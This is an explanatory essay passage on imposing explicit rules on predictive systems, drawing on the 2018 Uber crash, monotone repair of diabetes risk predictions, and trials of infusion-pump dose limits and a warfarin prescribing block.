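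The fatal Uber crash of 2018 shows how an assumption about the road can cause harm. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected the victim more than five seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was not at a crossing, and it was not designed to allow for people crossing elsewhere. A rule that matched all the training data could have had the same effect if nobody in the data crossed away from a crossing. The ROAD-R team checked its rules against its own labels, but this removes a false rule only when the videos contain an exception to it.

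### Medical risk scores

For some medical rules, we can prove that correcting a model's predictions to obey the rule is harmless. In the UK Biobank study, predicted diabetes risks often fell as the prediction period grew longer, although the true risk cannot. If a model predicts risks of 3%, 5% and 4% over one, two and three years, the nearest sequence that never falls is 3%, 4.5% and 4.5%.

This repair cannot increase the total squared error. Anyone who has developed diabetes within two years has also developed it within three, so the real outcomes, written as 0 or 1 for each period, also never fall as the period lengthens. Sequences that never fall form a convex set, and moving a prediction from outside a convex set to the nearest point in it brings the prediction closer to every point in the set, including the real outcome. For a patient who stays healthy, the sum of squared errors falls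 from 0.00500 to 0.00495.

Raising the third risk to match the second also obeys the rule, giving 3%, 5% and 5%, but it increases the healthy patient's error to 0.00590. The nearest-point argument also holds only if the rule is true and the feasible set is convex. It does not apply to the labels in ROAD-R, where the repair with the fewest changes made detection worse.

A 1% improvement in squared error would be unlikely to change anyone's treatment. Consistent risks may still matter to a doctor who would distrust a model that gave a lower risk for three years than for two, but the study did not test this. It was retrospective, using records of patients whose care the model had not influenced. The experiments with MedSAM and blood cells also compared predictions with existing labels and did not measure patient outcomes.

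### Dose limits and drug warnings in hospitals

Hospitals have used explicit limits for decades in software with no learned model. Trials of this software can show what happens when a rule is used in clinical practice, but not whether the same rule would improve a neural network.

Many infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, contain a library of dose limits. A nurse can override a soft limit but not a hard one. Rothschild and colleagues tested such pumps on heart surgery patients and reported in 2005 that switching on the limits and warnings did not measurably reduce serious medication errors. Nurses had bypassed the drug library in about a quarter of cases, so the limits did not apply to those infusions. The researchers thought this probably explained part of the result.

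In 2010, Strom and colleagues reported a randomised trial of a stricter rule, an almost unavoidable block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that can make its effect dangerously strong. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the blocks, compared with 14% in the control group. The trial ended early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.
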